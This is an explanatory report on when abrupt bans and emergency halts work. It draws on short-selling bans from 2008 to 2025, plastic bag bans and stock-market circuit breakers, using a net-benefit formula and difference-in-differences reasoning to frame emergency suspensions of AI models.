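# When Abrupt Bans on a Technology Work, and What This Means for Emergency AI Halts

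## What counts as an abrupt prohibition, and how to tell whether it worked

An abrupt prohibition is a ban, halt or withdrawal that takes effect within hours or days, with little or no notice to users. Governments, regulators and companies use one when they believe a technology or practice is doing harm faster than ordinary rule-making can address it. On 18 September 2008, after the market had closed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short sales (bets on a falling share price) in 797 financial stocks with immediate effect (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, *Shackling Short Sellers*, 2013). More recent examples in AI include Italy's blocking of a chatbot in 2023 and the suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

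After an abrupt prohibition, some people can ignore it, others can switch to something just as harmful, and legitimate users can lose something they needed. If the authority reverses its decision, the public may also be slower to believe it next time. Judging whether the prohibition worked requires weighing these problems against the harm it prevented, usually with data from the weeks when reliable measurement is hardest.

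### Bans, halts, suspensions and withdrawals

Unlike a ban, a halt has a planned end, which comes on a set date, under a rule or by a decision. A halt may also have a restart condition, which is something that someone must show or fix before the activity resumes.

American finance uses two terms for temporary stops in trading, and both are halts in the sense used here. According to FINRA's *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, a trading halt typically lasts less than an hour and gives investors time to digest news. A suspension is an SEC order that stops trading for up to ten business days when the SEC believes investors may be at risk. It has an end date but no condition for restarting trading. FINRA warns that, because the law strictly limits a suspension's length, trading can resume while the SEC's concern remains.

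In this report, a withdrawal removes a product or model that people are already using. Under the EU's AI Act, this is a "recall", which covers disabling a system that organisations already have, while "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't fully do either, because it does not control the downloaded copies.

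### Stopping a harm and stopping a tool

Many disputes about emergency bans are over whether a measure prohibits a harmful use of a technology or the technology itself. A law against telephone fraud barely affects honest callers. Banning telephones would also reduce fraud, but the harm to honest callers would far outweigh the benefit.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes this as the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. The paper divides the possible measures into restricting the capability itself, limiting the harm once misuse has happened, and responding afterwards, for example by prosecuting. Restrictions on capability tend to be the bluntest, because whoever imposes them knows least about the circumstances of each use. For example, a question about how to break into a network may come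 from a criminal or from the network's own security staff.

A few tools have hardly any good use. Anderljung and Hazell's example is DeepNude, an application that removes the clothes from people in photographs. Drug-discovery software is a much harder case because it can be used to find both medicines and toxins. In 2021 two researchers reversed the toxicity setting in one such program, and within a few hours it had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins on a 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions on capability where later measures would not suffice, the potential harm is high and a targeted way to intervene exists. A halt of an entire general-purpose model is poorly targeted, so the case for it has to rest on the size of the harm and the lack of a better option.

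### What people do when a ban arrives

Coverage is the share of the harmful activity that the prohibition reaches. One example is plastic bags, which hundreds of American towns, counties and states have restricted. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, used records from 45,067 shoreline cleanups to measure the effects of those policies. According to Scientific American, they found that complete bans worked better than bans on only some types of plastic bag.

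Evasion is continued use that breaks the ban. Before Philadelphia's plastic bag ban, 64% of shoppers at a sample of grocery stores used at least one plastic bag. The City of Philadelphia reported that 4.1% did after 1 October 2021. If all of this remaining use broke the ban, evasion was about one-sixteenth of the earlier use.

Displacement is movement to a lawful substitute, another provider or another country. The economist Rebecca Taylor tracked sales in California as 139 cities and counties banned disposable shopping bags. Shoppers used 40 million pounds less carryout plastic a year, but they bought almost 12 million pounds more bin bags to replace the free ones they had been using as bin liners. That offset about 29% of the reduction, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Banning Plastic Bags Doesn’t Work as Intended*.

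An anticipation effect is a change in people's behaviour before a prohibition because they expect it. Canada's prime minister announced a freeze on handgun sales on 30 May 2022, before the legislation had passed. One shop sold 100 handguns, almost its entire stock, in three days, according to TRT World's *Canada sees upward trend in gun sales as government proposes restrictions* (2022). That August, the government temporarily banned handgun imports to counter the rush (BTPM, *Canada temporarily bans handgun imports ahead of total freeze*, 2022).

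An abrupt ban damages an authority's credibility if it causes a lasting loss of trust in the authority's later decisions. In March 2021 many European countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots, and most resumed about a week later. Critics warned that the pause would frighten people away from vaccination. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not, and found no significant difference in later vaccination. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) used a survey and found that, in the countries that paused, the share of unvaccinated people who said they were unlikely to accept a vaccine rose by about 7 percentage points.

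The two results are compatible. The survey recruited its respondents through Facebook and ended in March, days after the scare, while the vaccination figures ran into May and recorded what people did. Doubt that fades within weeks does real but small harm. If a pause reduces trust, though, the loss may spread beyond the paused product. After a similar American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, people whom the pause had put off were less inclined towards all the vaccines, according to *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*.

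### A bookkeeping formula

The following formula puts these quantities on one line. It is this report's own and comes from no published source.

net benefit = T × [H × c × (1 − e − d × r) − B] − K

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | days the prohibition is in force |
| H | daily harm from the activity if nobody intervened |
| c | coverage, as a share of that harm |
| e | share of covered use that continues by evasion |
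| d | share of covered use that moves to substitutes |
| r | harm per unit of use on the substitute, relative to the prohibited thing |
| B | legitimate benefit lost per day |
| K | lasting costs, including credibility cost |

H, B and K must be in the same unit, whether money, deaths or a cruder measure. A share e of the covered use continues as before, a share d moves elsewhere, and the rest stops. The use that moves still does harm, at the rate r, so d × r is the part of the harm that continues elsewhere. Anticipation has no symbol of its own, but it can lower c. For example, handguns that people buy before a freeze stay in their homes.

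Anderljung and Hazell make a similar comparison using two ratios. The first divides the total harm of misuse by the total value of good use, and the second divides the proportion of harm that a measure removes by the proportion of good use that it destroys. The product of the two ratios is the harm removed divided by the value lost, and a product above 1 corresponds to a positive figure inside the formula's square brackets. Unlike the ratios, the formula also includes duration and lasting costs. It separates evasion from displacement because enforcement can reduce evasion but can't stop people from switching to a lawful substitute.

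Take invented numbers: H = 100, c = 0.9, e = 0.1, d = 0.6 and B = 40. Suppose first that the substitute is nearly as harmful as the prohibited thing, with r = 0.9. The daily result is

100 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.54) − 40 = 32.4 − 40 = −7.6

The ban does more damage than good, and every extra day makes matters worse. Now let r = 0.2, and change nothing else:

100 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.12) − 40 = 70.2 − 40 = +30.2

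Coverage and evasion are the same in both cases, so the substitute determines whether the net effect is positive or negative. With these numbers, the sign changes at an r of about 0.76. Legitimate use also affects the result. If the prohibited thing had no good uses, B would be zero and even the ban with the harmful substitute would gain 32.4 a day. Lasting harm can outweigh a ban's daily gains. Ten days at +30.2 yield 302 units, but if a clumsy reversal then does 400 units of damage to trust, the authority ends up 98 units worse off than if it had done nothing.

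Substitutes can entirely cancel the gain from a restriction. In August 2010, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin replaced the pill with a version that was harder to abuse. Opioid consumption stopped rising, but heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Evans, Lieber and Power concluded that for each opioid death prevented, there was one more heroin death.

The value of r also depends on which harm one counts. In Taylor's study, bin bags offset 29% of the saving in plastic by weight. They probably offset much less of the reduction in beach litter, since bin liners usually go to landfill full of rubbish.

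### Difference-in-differences

Estimating any of these quantities requires judging what would have happened without the ban, so comparing before with after is rarely enough. Plastic bags' share of American shoreline litter grew even in places that restricted them, but it grew faster in places without restrictions, as Oremus explained in UDaily's *Efficacy of plastic bag bans*. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the restrictions failed, but Papp and Oremus found that they cut the bags' share of litter by 25 to 47% relative to places without them. They also found no change for straws, water bottles and bottle caps, which the policies did not cover.

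In this method, called difference-in-differences, the researcher takes the change in the group that the ban affects and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it does not affect. For example, during the 2008 short-selling ban, short sales fell from 21.4% to 10.0% of trading volume in the banned stocks and from 18.4% to 17.0% in similar stocks outside the ban. Subtracting the second drop (about 1.4 percentage points) from the first (about 11.4) gives an estimated reduction of roughly 10 points due to the ban.

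The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, along with anything that affects both equally. The remainder is the effect of the ban only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus (2020), in *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies*, call this the common trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe how the group subject to the ban would have changed without it.

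### Why emergencies are hard to evaluate

Goodman-Bacon and Marcus illustrate the difficulties by comparing Madrid, which locked down on 14 March 2020, with Liverpool, which locked down ten days later. Spanish officials had already urged social distancing on 9 March and closed the schools on the 13th, and they banned public events on the same day as the lockdown. If infections then fell faster in Madrid than in Liverpool, researchers could not tell which measure caused the difference. Financial emergencies have the same problem. The short-selling ban coincided with news of the US government's bank rescue, so Boehmer and colleagues had great trouble isolating the ban's effect on share prices.

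Authorities also act when a problem is at its worst. Madrid's outbreak was growing faster than the other city's and peaked earlier, and an outbreak past its peak declines with or without a lockdown. People in both cities had also begun to protect themselves, and were using public transport less some days before the orders came. The earlier peak and the change in behavior both make the lockdown look more effective than it was.

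Other distortions make a ban's effect look smaller than it is. About 3,000 football fans travelled from Spain to Liverpool on 11 March, and a lockdown that stops such journeys also protects Liverpool, which shrinks the measured difference between the two places. In markets, the effect can instead look larger, because traders who may not short one stock can short another outside the ban. Short selling then rises in the comparison group, and the estimate overstates how much the ban reduced it.

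Estimates of a ban's effect can be wrong if people react before it starts. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the usual estimate equals the true effect minus the anticipation effect, provided the groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody decided on the policy. Suppose a region normally sells 100 handguns a week, the announcement of a ban pushes sales to 150, and the ban then cuts them to 20, while sales elsewhere stay flat. The estimated fall is 130, but the true fall is 80, because the other 50 comes from people rushing to buy before the ban. A ban without notice largely avoids this error, though not the errors that come with a crisis.

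Even careful studies can give unstable answers. *COVID-19 Mobility Policies Impacts* (Weill, Stigler and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the effect of emergency rules on people's movements and found that minor changes to a standard method could reverse the sign of the estimated effect for the same policy. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus recommend estimating effects day by day, which exposes trends that began before the measure, and stating the likely direction of each remaining bias. Stating the direction of bias is more useful for bans made in a hurry, because a study that finds an effect is more credible if its known biases all work against finding one.

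### From finance to AI

Evidence from finance has all these problems, but it is still better than the evidence from almost any other field. Exchanges record the time, price and volume of every short sale, so researchers can see how much of the prohibited activity continued, compare hundreds of banned stocks with similar ones that were not banned, and measure the damage in money. Finance also resembles AI in some ways. Users can switch quickly, substitutes are often a few clicks away or in another country, and the prohibited tool has legitimate uses. Boehmer and colleagues point out that most financial economists regard short sellers as people who uncover overvalued companies.

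The comparison is weak on the measurement that matters most, because an AI provider mostly cannot see the harm. It can count the requests to its own model, so it may know roughly what a halt covers and which customers lose by it. But a fraudulent email has no reliable mark showing which model wrote it, and a user who moves to a competitor, or to an open-weight model on a private computer, disappears from the provider's records. Anderljung and Hazell do not say how to estimate their ratios from data. The result in the invented example depended entirely on r, and for AI misuse any value of r is close to a guess.

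The harms also differ in frequency. Trading losses are frequent and mostly small, so a few weeks of data can reveal a change. An emergency halt of an AI model may be meant to prevent one rare attack, and if no attack follows, we could not tell even from perfect records whether the halt worked or was never needed. Financial cases can still help with e and d, by showing how quickly people leave a prohibited activity and where they go, but estimates of H for AI will have to come from other sources.

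## Bans on short selling, 2008 to 2025

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If the share price falls from $50 to $40, the short seller keeps the $10 difference, less fees. If it rises to $70, the short seller loses $20. Short sales made up 24% of trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005, according to *Market Declines* (Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, 2012), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most short sales come from professional dealers, who often close their positions within minutes. Regulators worry about the investors who hold short positions for longer because they think the shares are overpriced.

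Some bans forbid only "naked" short sales, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares in time to deliver them. Others, called covered bans, also forbid sales by people who have borrowed the shares, and so in practice end most short selling.

### Bear raids and price discovery

The argument for a ban starts with the "bear raid", in which traders sell a sound company's shares to push the price down and profit from the fall. This should fail against most companies because the raider has to buy the shares back to take a profit and, as Battalio and colleagues explain, buying pushes the price up by about as much as selling pushed it down.

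A raid can pay if the low price itself damages the company. In a 2008 model by the economists Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel, for example, managers treat a falling share price as bad news about a good project and cancel it. The company is then worth less, and the raider can buy the shares back cheaply.

Short selling threatens banks more than other companies because banks depend on short-term loans. *Short-selling bans and bank stability* (Beber, Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke in which creditors limit how much they will lend relative to the value of a bank's shares. If short selling lowers the share price enough, the bank breaches the limit, creditors withdraw their money, and the bank has to sell long-term assets quickly at poor prices. The losses reduce the bank's value, so a share price that was too low when the short selling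 began can be correct by the end. A bank far from its limit would survive the same short selling, so the model supports temporary bans on shorting weak banks but gives little reason to protect strong ones.

Opponents of a ban argue that it impedes price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices, because short sellers have a reason to look for bad news. James Chanos, for example, thought the energy company Enron's accounts looked suspicious and bet against it months before it collapsed.

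Economists disagree about how a ban on short selling affects prices. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that prices would rise too high, because only optimists and existing owners would still be trading. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia replied in 1987 that sensible investors know the pessimists are missing and allow for their absence. In their model, a ban does not make shares too expensive on average, but prices take longer to reflect bad news.

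### The American order of September 2008

The SEC banned the shorting of financial stocks on the evening of 18 September 2008, after Britain announced a similar ban covering 32 stocks earlier that day. The SEC's order was initially set to last ten business days, and the law allowed the SEC to extend it to a total of thirty calendar days. On 2 October the SEC extended it until three business days after Congress's bank rescue became law, or until 17 October if that came sooner. The ban ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

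The SEC wrote the order in a hurry. Its list of 797 stocks left out some plainly financial companies, and within three days it had made the stock exchanges responsible for the list. The exchanges added more than 130 companies, including General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance businesses. Eight companies asked to be removed. Some were brokers and asset managers, and Boehmer and colleagues suggest they may have feared looking hypocritical, since part of their income depended on short selling.

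The 2008 order exempted registered market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at any time and often have to sell shares they do not yet own. The exemption drew on experience from September 1931, when the New York Stock Exchange banned all short sales, including those by market makers. Buyers realised that few people could now sell to them, and prices jumped. The 2008 order did forbid market makers to sell short if they knew that the sale would help a customer build a bet against a listed company, which gave them a good reason to avoid asking customers why they were trading.

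The ban stopped most short selling in large companies. Boehmer and colleagues paired 727 stocks covered by the ban with stocks that were never covered, matching them by exchange and by similar market value and trading volume. In the largest quarter of companies covered, short sales fell from 28.2% of trading volume to 6.6%, a drop of about 77%. In the smallest quarter, they fell only from 12.7% to 10.5%. The remaining short sales were probably made by market makers, who were exempt, so there is little sign of evasion.

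The ban also made trading more expensive. The usual measure is the effective spread, roughly what an investor loses by buying a share and immediately selling it. For large companies covered by the ban, the spread averaged 0.76% during the ban and 0.29% at other times, so buying and immediately selling $10,000 of shares cost about $76 instead of $29. For the matched companies not covered by the ban, the cost rose only from $23 to $30. In the first week after the ban ended, the spread for the large companies it had covered narrowed by 0.17 percentage points relative to their matches.

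Prices also swung more within the day. In the largest quarter of companies, the gap between a day's highest and lowest price widened by an extra 3.4% of the share price. Boehmer and colleagues put little weight on this result, because other events that month could also have made bank shares volatile and the swings did not shrink when the ban ended.

Spreads widened despite the exemption because firms it didn't cover did much of the market's dealing. High-frequency trading firms offered to buy and sell all day without being registered as market makers, so the ban applied to them. With those competitors gone, the remaining dealers could charge more.

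Battalio and colleagues estimate the extra cost of trading stock options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) at $500 million. Boehmer and colleagues had earlier estimated an extra cost of more than $600 million for trading the shares themselves. The total is above $1 billion, or roughly $80 million per trading day. We can use this figure for B, the legitimate benefit lost per day, though it is probably too high for the economy as a whole because some of investors' losses became profit for the remaining dealers.

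### Did the ban hold up share prices?

On 19 September 2008, the first day of the ban, the original banned stocks rose by an average of 6.68% and the stocks matched with them by 3.48%. The difference may not have been due to the ban, because on the same day Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a plan to buy bad assets from banks, which would lift bank shares with or without a ban.

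If shares rose because pessimists could not sell short, as in Miller's theory, they should have fallen back when short selling resumed on 9 October. If they rose because the government was about to give banks money, the gain should have lasted. Boehmer and colleagues found no fall that day, and the stocks covered by the ban outperformed matched stocks by about 30% through the end of the year. Applying that 30% to the companies' total market value gives about $1.1 trillion, which is close to the rescue's initial $700 billion plus other government guarantees.

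The companies that joined the list late provide a second check. The sample included 62 of them, many of which were industrial firms with a finance arm, so the bank rescue mattered less to their value. Their shares didn't jump when they were added to the list, and over the whole period they did slightly worse than their matches. This is good evidence against a price effect, but it is weakened because some of these companies had asked to join the list, and investors may have taken the request as a sign of trouble.

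Battalio and colleagues add that financial stocks fell by more than 12% while the ban was in force and stabilised soon after it ended. This before-and-after comparison proves little on its own, but it shows that the ban missed the SEC's announced aim.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, changed his mind within four months. On 19 September he said that the order "will restore equilibrium to markets". On 31 December he told Reuters that the commission, knowing what it now knew, "would not do it again" because the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) opens with both statements.

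None of these studies measures whether the reversal damaged trust in the SEC. The admission may even have increased trust, because investors then knew what to expect next time. In February 2010 the SEC adopted a much narrower rule. If a share falls by 10% in a day, then for the rest of that day and the next, traders may short it only at a price above the current best bid.

### Where the short sellers went

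Investors who could not short a bank's shares in September 2008 could still buy options that would gain value if the shares fell, but few seem to have switched. Battalio and Schultz, cited by Boehmer and colleagues, found that trading in options on financial stocks hardly changed. Options had become expensive, partly because the dealers who sell them protect themselves by shorting the shares.

The displaced short selling moved to a single exchange-traded fund, a type of fund that the SEC's order did not cover. Such a fund holds a portfolio of shares and itself trades on an exchange like a share, so investors can short it too. Karmaziene and Sokolovski (2022), in *Short-Selling Equity Exchange Traded Funds and Its Effect on Stock Market Liquidity*, examined 198 of these funds and found no increase in shorting across the whole group, or even in the funds that held only financial companies.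 The exception was the largest fund, known as the Spider, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The number of its shares held short rose by an average of 35% during the ban, and new short positions peaked at about $5 billion.

About 70 of the companies in the Spider were on the banned list. An investor could bet against the banks by shorting the whole fund and buying shares in its large companies that were not on the list. Karmaziene and Sokolovski found signs that investors did this. Buying pressure rose in the fund's large unbanned companies. Short selling of those companies and of another popular index fund fell, whereas both should have risen if investors had simply become more pessimistic about the whole market. The Spider was also cheap to borrow and easy to trade, and a short position in it did not reveal which companies the investor was betting against.

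This substitute probably put less pressure on each bank than direct short selling. Most of the fund's value was in other companies, and $5 billion was small compared with the roughly $3.4 trillion value of the companies covered by the ban. In the bookkeeping formula, both d and r were low. The substitute also reduced the ban's side effects. Trading conditions worsened about 30% less for banned stocks in the Spider than for similar banned stocks outside it.

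*The 2008 Short-Selling Ban's Impact on Tail Risk* (2024) suggests that the ban's effect also depended on whether investors had substitutes for short selling. The study estimates how far each stock would tend to fall on the market's worst days. During the ban, this crash risk rose by up to 17% for banned stocks compared with others, mainly because of the largest companies. The risk fell for stocks without options, which left investors no easy substitute for a short sale. This is what we would expect if the ban reduced risk only where it was hard to get round. But the evidence is thin, because the study compares about 550 banned companies with only about 80 others, and companies without options also tend to be small.

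### The same experiment in thirty countries

The American ban coincided with the American rescue, but most other countries had no rescue on the day their bans began. Some countries banned short selling only in financial stocks, some in all stocks and some not at all, and the bans began and ended on different dates. Beber and Pagano used these differences to study 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009.

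Outside the United States, they found no sign that bans raised share prices, and by one of their methods, bans on naked short selling were associated with lower returns. This makes the rescue a more convincing explanation of the American price rise.

Bans also made prices slower to reflect news. When prices reflect news immediately, past price changes don't help predict future ones. Prices behaved this way for 53% of stocks outside the bans, but only 39% of stocks under them. The delay was greatest in falling markets, when investors most needed to know which companies were in trouble.

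The effect on trading costs is harder to estimate. In the twelve countries that banned only financial stocks, bans on covered short selling were associated with quoted spreads 2.75 percentage points wider. When Beber and Pagano allowed for changes that affected the whole market each day, the figure fell to 0.46 points. Most of the apparent damage therefore came from the crisis, though a clear effect of the bans remained. The worldwide averages also depend heavily on Japan and South Korea, which had long bans on all stocks. Boehmer and colleagues point out that these two countries account for 62% of the days under a ban, while the United States accounts for 1%.

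Requiring short sellers to disclose large positions was milder than a ban and worked better. Bid-ask spreads narrowed where regulators imposed this rule. Beber and Pagano think short sellers trade less aggressively when they know others are watching.

### Europe's later bans

On 11 August 2011, during the euro area's government debt crisis, Belgium, France, Italy and Spain announced bans on shorting financial stocks. Banks approved of the bans. The Spanish banking association (AEB) said in its *Press Release on the prohibition of short selling* (2011) that the volatility in banks' shares lacked objective justification and could seriously harm financial stability.

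Share prices are an indirect test of that argument, since the fear was that banks would fail. Beber and colleagues therefore measured default risk in the crises of 2008 and 2011, using a statistical estimate of each company's chance of defaulting within three months and the price of credit default swaps. These swaps work like insurance against a borrower's default and cost more when investors think default is likelier. Under the 2011 bans, the estimated default risk of banks more than doubled compared with the typical bank, and the price of the swaps rose by 92%. The increase was larger for weaker banks, which a ban should help most.

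Regulators impose bans when banks are already in trouble, and the study tries to account for this in two ways. It compares financial companies covered by the bans with others of similar size, debt and capital, and it predicts the 2011 bans from how readily each regulator had acted in 2008. Bans were still associated with higher risk. One possible reason is that they stop investors who monitor a bank's managers from expressing their doubts through short selling.

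Arce and Mayordomo reached the opposite conclusion for Spain in *The Impact of the 2011 Short-Sale Ban on Financial Stability* (2016). Before the ban, Spanish banks with larger short positions against them had a higher risk of default. After it, banks' default risk fell relative to that of non-financial companies, and it fell most for the banks that short sellers had targeted most. An earlier version of the paper, *Short-sale constraints and financial stability*, reports that medium-sized banks benefited but large ones did not. The ban also shifted some short selling to non-financial companies.

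The two studies differ mainly in their comparison groups. The international study compares banks in countries that imposed bans with banks elsewhere, but several of the countries with bans were at the centre of the debt crisis. Matching banks on size, debt and capital does not account for the risk that a bank's own government might default, which could make the bans look worse than they were.

The Spanish study avoids that problem by staying inside one country, but the European Central Bank had begun buying Spanish government bonds three days before the ban. Banks held many of those bonds, so the purchases should have helped them more than they helped other companies, which could make the ban look better than it was. *The 2008 Short-Selling Ban’s Impact on Tail Risk* reports that a third study, by Félix and colleagues, concluded that the 2011 bans made banned stocks less likely to crash together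 but raised the risk of a sudden jump in their prices.

Spain let its 2011 ban lapse in February 2012, then banned short selling of all shares from 23 July that year, according to UC3M's *Are Short-Selling Bans Effective?*. In 2017 it imposed a much narrower ban. Shares in Liberbank had fallen by 43% in three trading sessions after European authorities closed down another bank, Banco Popular, and the Spanish regulator banned short selling of Liberbank alone for a month (The Corner's *The Doubtbul Reach Of An Exceptional Move*). This is close to the policy that follows from Brunnermeier and Oehmke's model, but a ban on one bank gives researchers almost no data.

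In March 2020, as the pandemic hit share prices, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain restricted short selling again. Losada and Martinez, two economists at the Spanish regulator, evaluated the regulator's own restrictions, which lasted until May, in *Analysis of the effect of restrictions on net short positions* (2020). They found no significant effect on the interest premium that investors demanded for lending to the companies. If short sellers had been pushing those companies towards default, the restrictions should have lowered this premium.

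### South Korea, 2023 to 2025

South Korea banned short selling of all stocks in March 2020 and allowed it again for large companies in May 2021. On 6 November 2023 it reimposed the full ban, at first until the end of June 2024. There was no banking crisis this time; the pressure came from small investors, who believed short sellers were cheating them, as Euromoney's *Korea's short-selling ban shows power of retail* describes. Blue Roof Politics' *Short Selling Returns to a Battered Stock Market*, a hostile commentary, calls the ban an attempt to please day traders before the April 2024 election.

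South Korea's ban later gained a condition for lifting it. In September 2024 the regulator extended the ban to 31 March 2025 so that a new system for detecting illegal naked short sales could be ready (Korea Pro's *South Korea's extended short-selling ban poses risk to market liquidity* (2024)). The ban ended on that date, after 16 months, according to S&P Global (2025). The condition was sensible because it addressed the complaint behind the ban and people could check whether the system existed. But short sellers who followed the rules also had to wait more than a year for the system.

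The ban covered every stock, so there were no unbanned Korean shares to compare with the banned ones, and the available evidence is weaker than for 2008. The market became more volatile after the ban began, and the ban did not stop the two stocks with the largest short positions on the main exchange from falling by 14% and 22%, according to KED Global's *Korean stock market volatility up since short-selling ban*. The main index fell by 3.0% on the day short selling returned. Japan's Nikkei index fell by about 4% that day as investors braced for new American tariffs, so the end of the ban may have had little to do with the fall in Korea.

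The ban may have damaged South Korea's reputation with foreign investors. The country wanted MSCI, whose indexes guide many large funds, to reclassify it as a developed market. Euromoney warned that the restrictions could make this less likely.

### The case for a ban

The best argument for these bans is that they are a cheap precaution against a rare disaster. The American ban of 2008 cost traders about $1.1 billion. If the failure of one more large bank would have cost the economy $100 billion (an invented but modest figure), the ban would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of such a failure by 1.1 percentage points. No study of average share prices could detect so small a change.

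A narrower ban would have cost even less. Boehmer and colleagues found that short selling fell sharply in eight of the largest financial companies, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, but that effective spreads for these companies widened by only 0.06 percentage points. Much of the cost came from covering hundreds of smaller companies whose failure would not have threatened anyone else.

This argument assumes that a ban makes a bank safer. If Beber and colleagues are right, a ban makes a bank less safe, and a small increase in risk would be just as hard to detect and just as expensive. On present evidence, the broad bans look like a mistake, and a short ban covering a few weak banks is unproven.

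In theory, short selling harms banks through their funding, so better evidence would have to come from there. Regulators could check whether depositors and short-term lenders withdrew money after short sellers attacked a bank, and whether the withdrawals slowed once a ban began. They would need to compare the banks covered by the ban with others that were not covered but were equally weak and equally exposed to the same government's debt. If bear raids were the problem, a ban should most help banks close to their borrowing limits, and the benefit should last after short selling resumes.

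A ban's effect is easier to test when the ban has a published trigger. The American rule of 2010 was in force on Monday 8 August 2011, when the S&P 500 fell by 6.66% after a rating agency downgraded US government debt. Battalio and colleagues found that stocks under the rule's restrictions did about 2 percentage points worse that day than other stocks. The restrictions applied to those stocks because they had dropped by at least 10% on the previous trading day, so they might have done worse on Monday anyway. Comparing stocks that had fallen by just over 10% with stocks that had fallen by just under 10% would remove most of that earlier difference.

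## Trading halts and fund gates with announced triggers

A published trigger makes a halt easier to study, but it also lets traders anticipate it. If enough of them sell early because they fear being unable to sell during the halt, the rule can speed up the price fall it was meant to contain. Circuit breakers in stock markets and withdrawal limits at money market funds give the best evidence on when this happens.

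### How a circuit breaker works

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage in one day. American exchanges introduced the first one in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Under the current version, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day and cannot start after 3:25 p.m. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from several large trading and investment firms, gives these details.

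Trading restarts with a reopening auction. Each stock's main exchange collects buy and sell orders, then looks for the single price that would match the most orders. South Korea's circuit breaker has triggers at index falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

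Single stocks have separate limits. Convex Trade's *What are circuit breakers in markets* explains that in the United States, trading in a stock pauses when its price moves more than a set percentage from a recent reference price. Chinese exchanges instead cap how far a share price can move in a day.

The main purpose of a pause is to give buyers time. During a fast fall, they may not know whether a share is cheap because of bad news or because its owners are desperate to sell, and a pause lets them find out and raise money. The presidential commission on the 1987 crash gave another reason, arguing that a collapsing market will stop anyway, through "chaos and system failure", so exchanges should plan the stop in advance. Pauses hurt people with ordinary reasons to trade, such as a fund manager who needs cash that afternoon.

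Exchanges have found it hard to choose the trigger. The first American rule set triggers in Dow points, which became smaller percentages as the index rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points, or 4.54%, stopped trading for 30 minutes. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the 550-point trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. They lowered the triggers to today's levels after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without a halt.

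### China's four-day circuit breaker

After share prices slumped in 2015, China's securities regulator, the CSRC, introduced a circuit breaker with tighter limits. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese stocks, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index spent most of the morning about 4% down. Its loss reached 5% about 13 minutes after the lunch break. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within six or seven minutes, and the market closed about an hour and a half early. An analyst at the bank UBS calculated that 11% of the day's turnover in the index's shares came in the last six minutes, according to a report reprinted by cnyes (2016). That is about two and a half times the average pace for the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy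 that shook global markets* (2016) quoted one head of sales trading as saying that investors "rushed to the door" during the first stage.

The CSRC defended the rule the next morning, saying that the breaker had provided a cooling-off period and that the market needed time to adapt (Science and Technology Daily, *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016).

On 7 January the index had fallen 5% by about 9:42, 12 minutes after the opening. Some trades went through while the exchanges' systems were shutting down, which took the fall to 5.38%, 1.6 percentage points short of the second trigger. Tang Weijie (2016), a Chinese newspaper reporter, wrote that the market reopened 15 minutes later and closed for the day after about two minutes. It was the shortest trading day on record in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

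The CSRC suspended the rule that evening, with effect from 8 January. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said its negative effect "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Kankan News (2016) reported that the CSRC also said some investors had traded early as the index neared a trigger, which pushed the index there faster.

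Investors had other reasons to sell. Disappointing economic data came out that week, and an emergency ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Rumours spread that these shareholders would sell heavily. The CSRC denied the rumours on 5 January and promised new limits on such sales, but it published the limits only after the market had shut on 7 January. The ban's known end date may therefore have added to the selling that the trading halt's known trigger encouraged that week.

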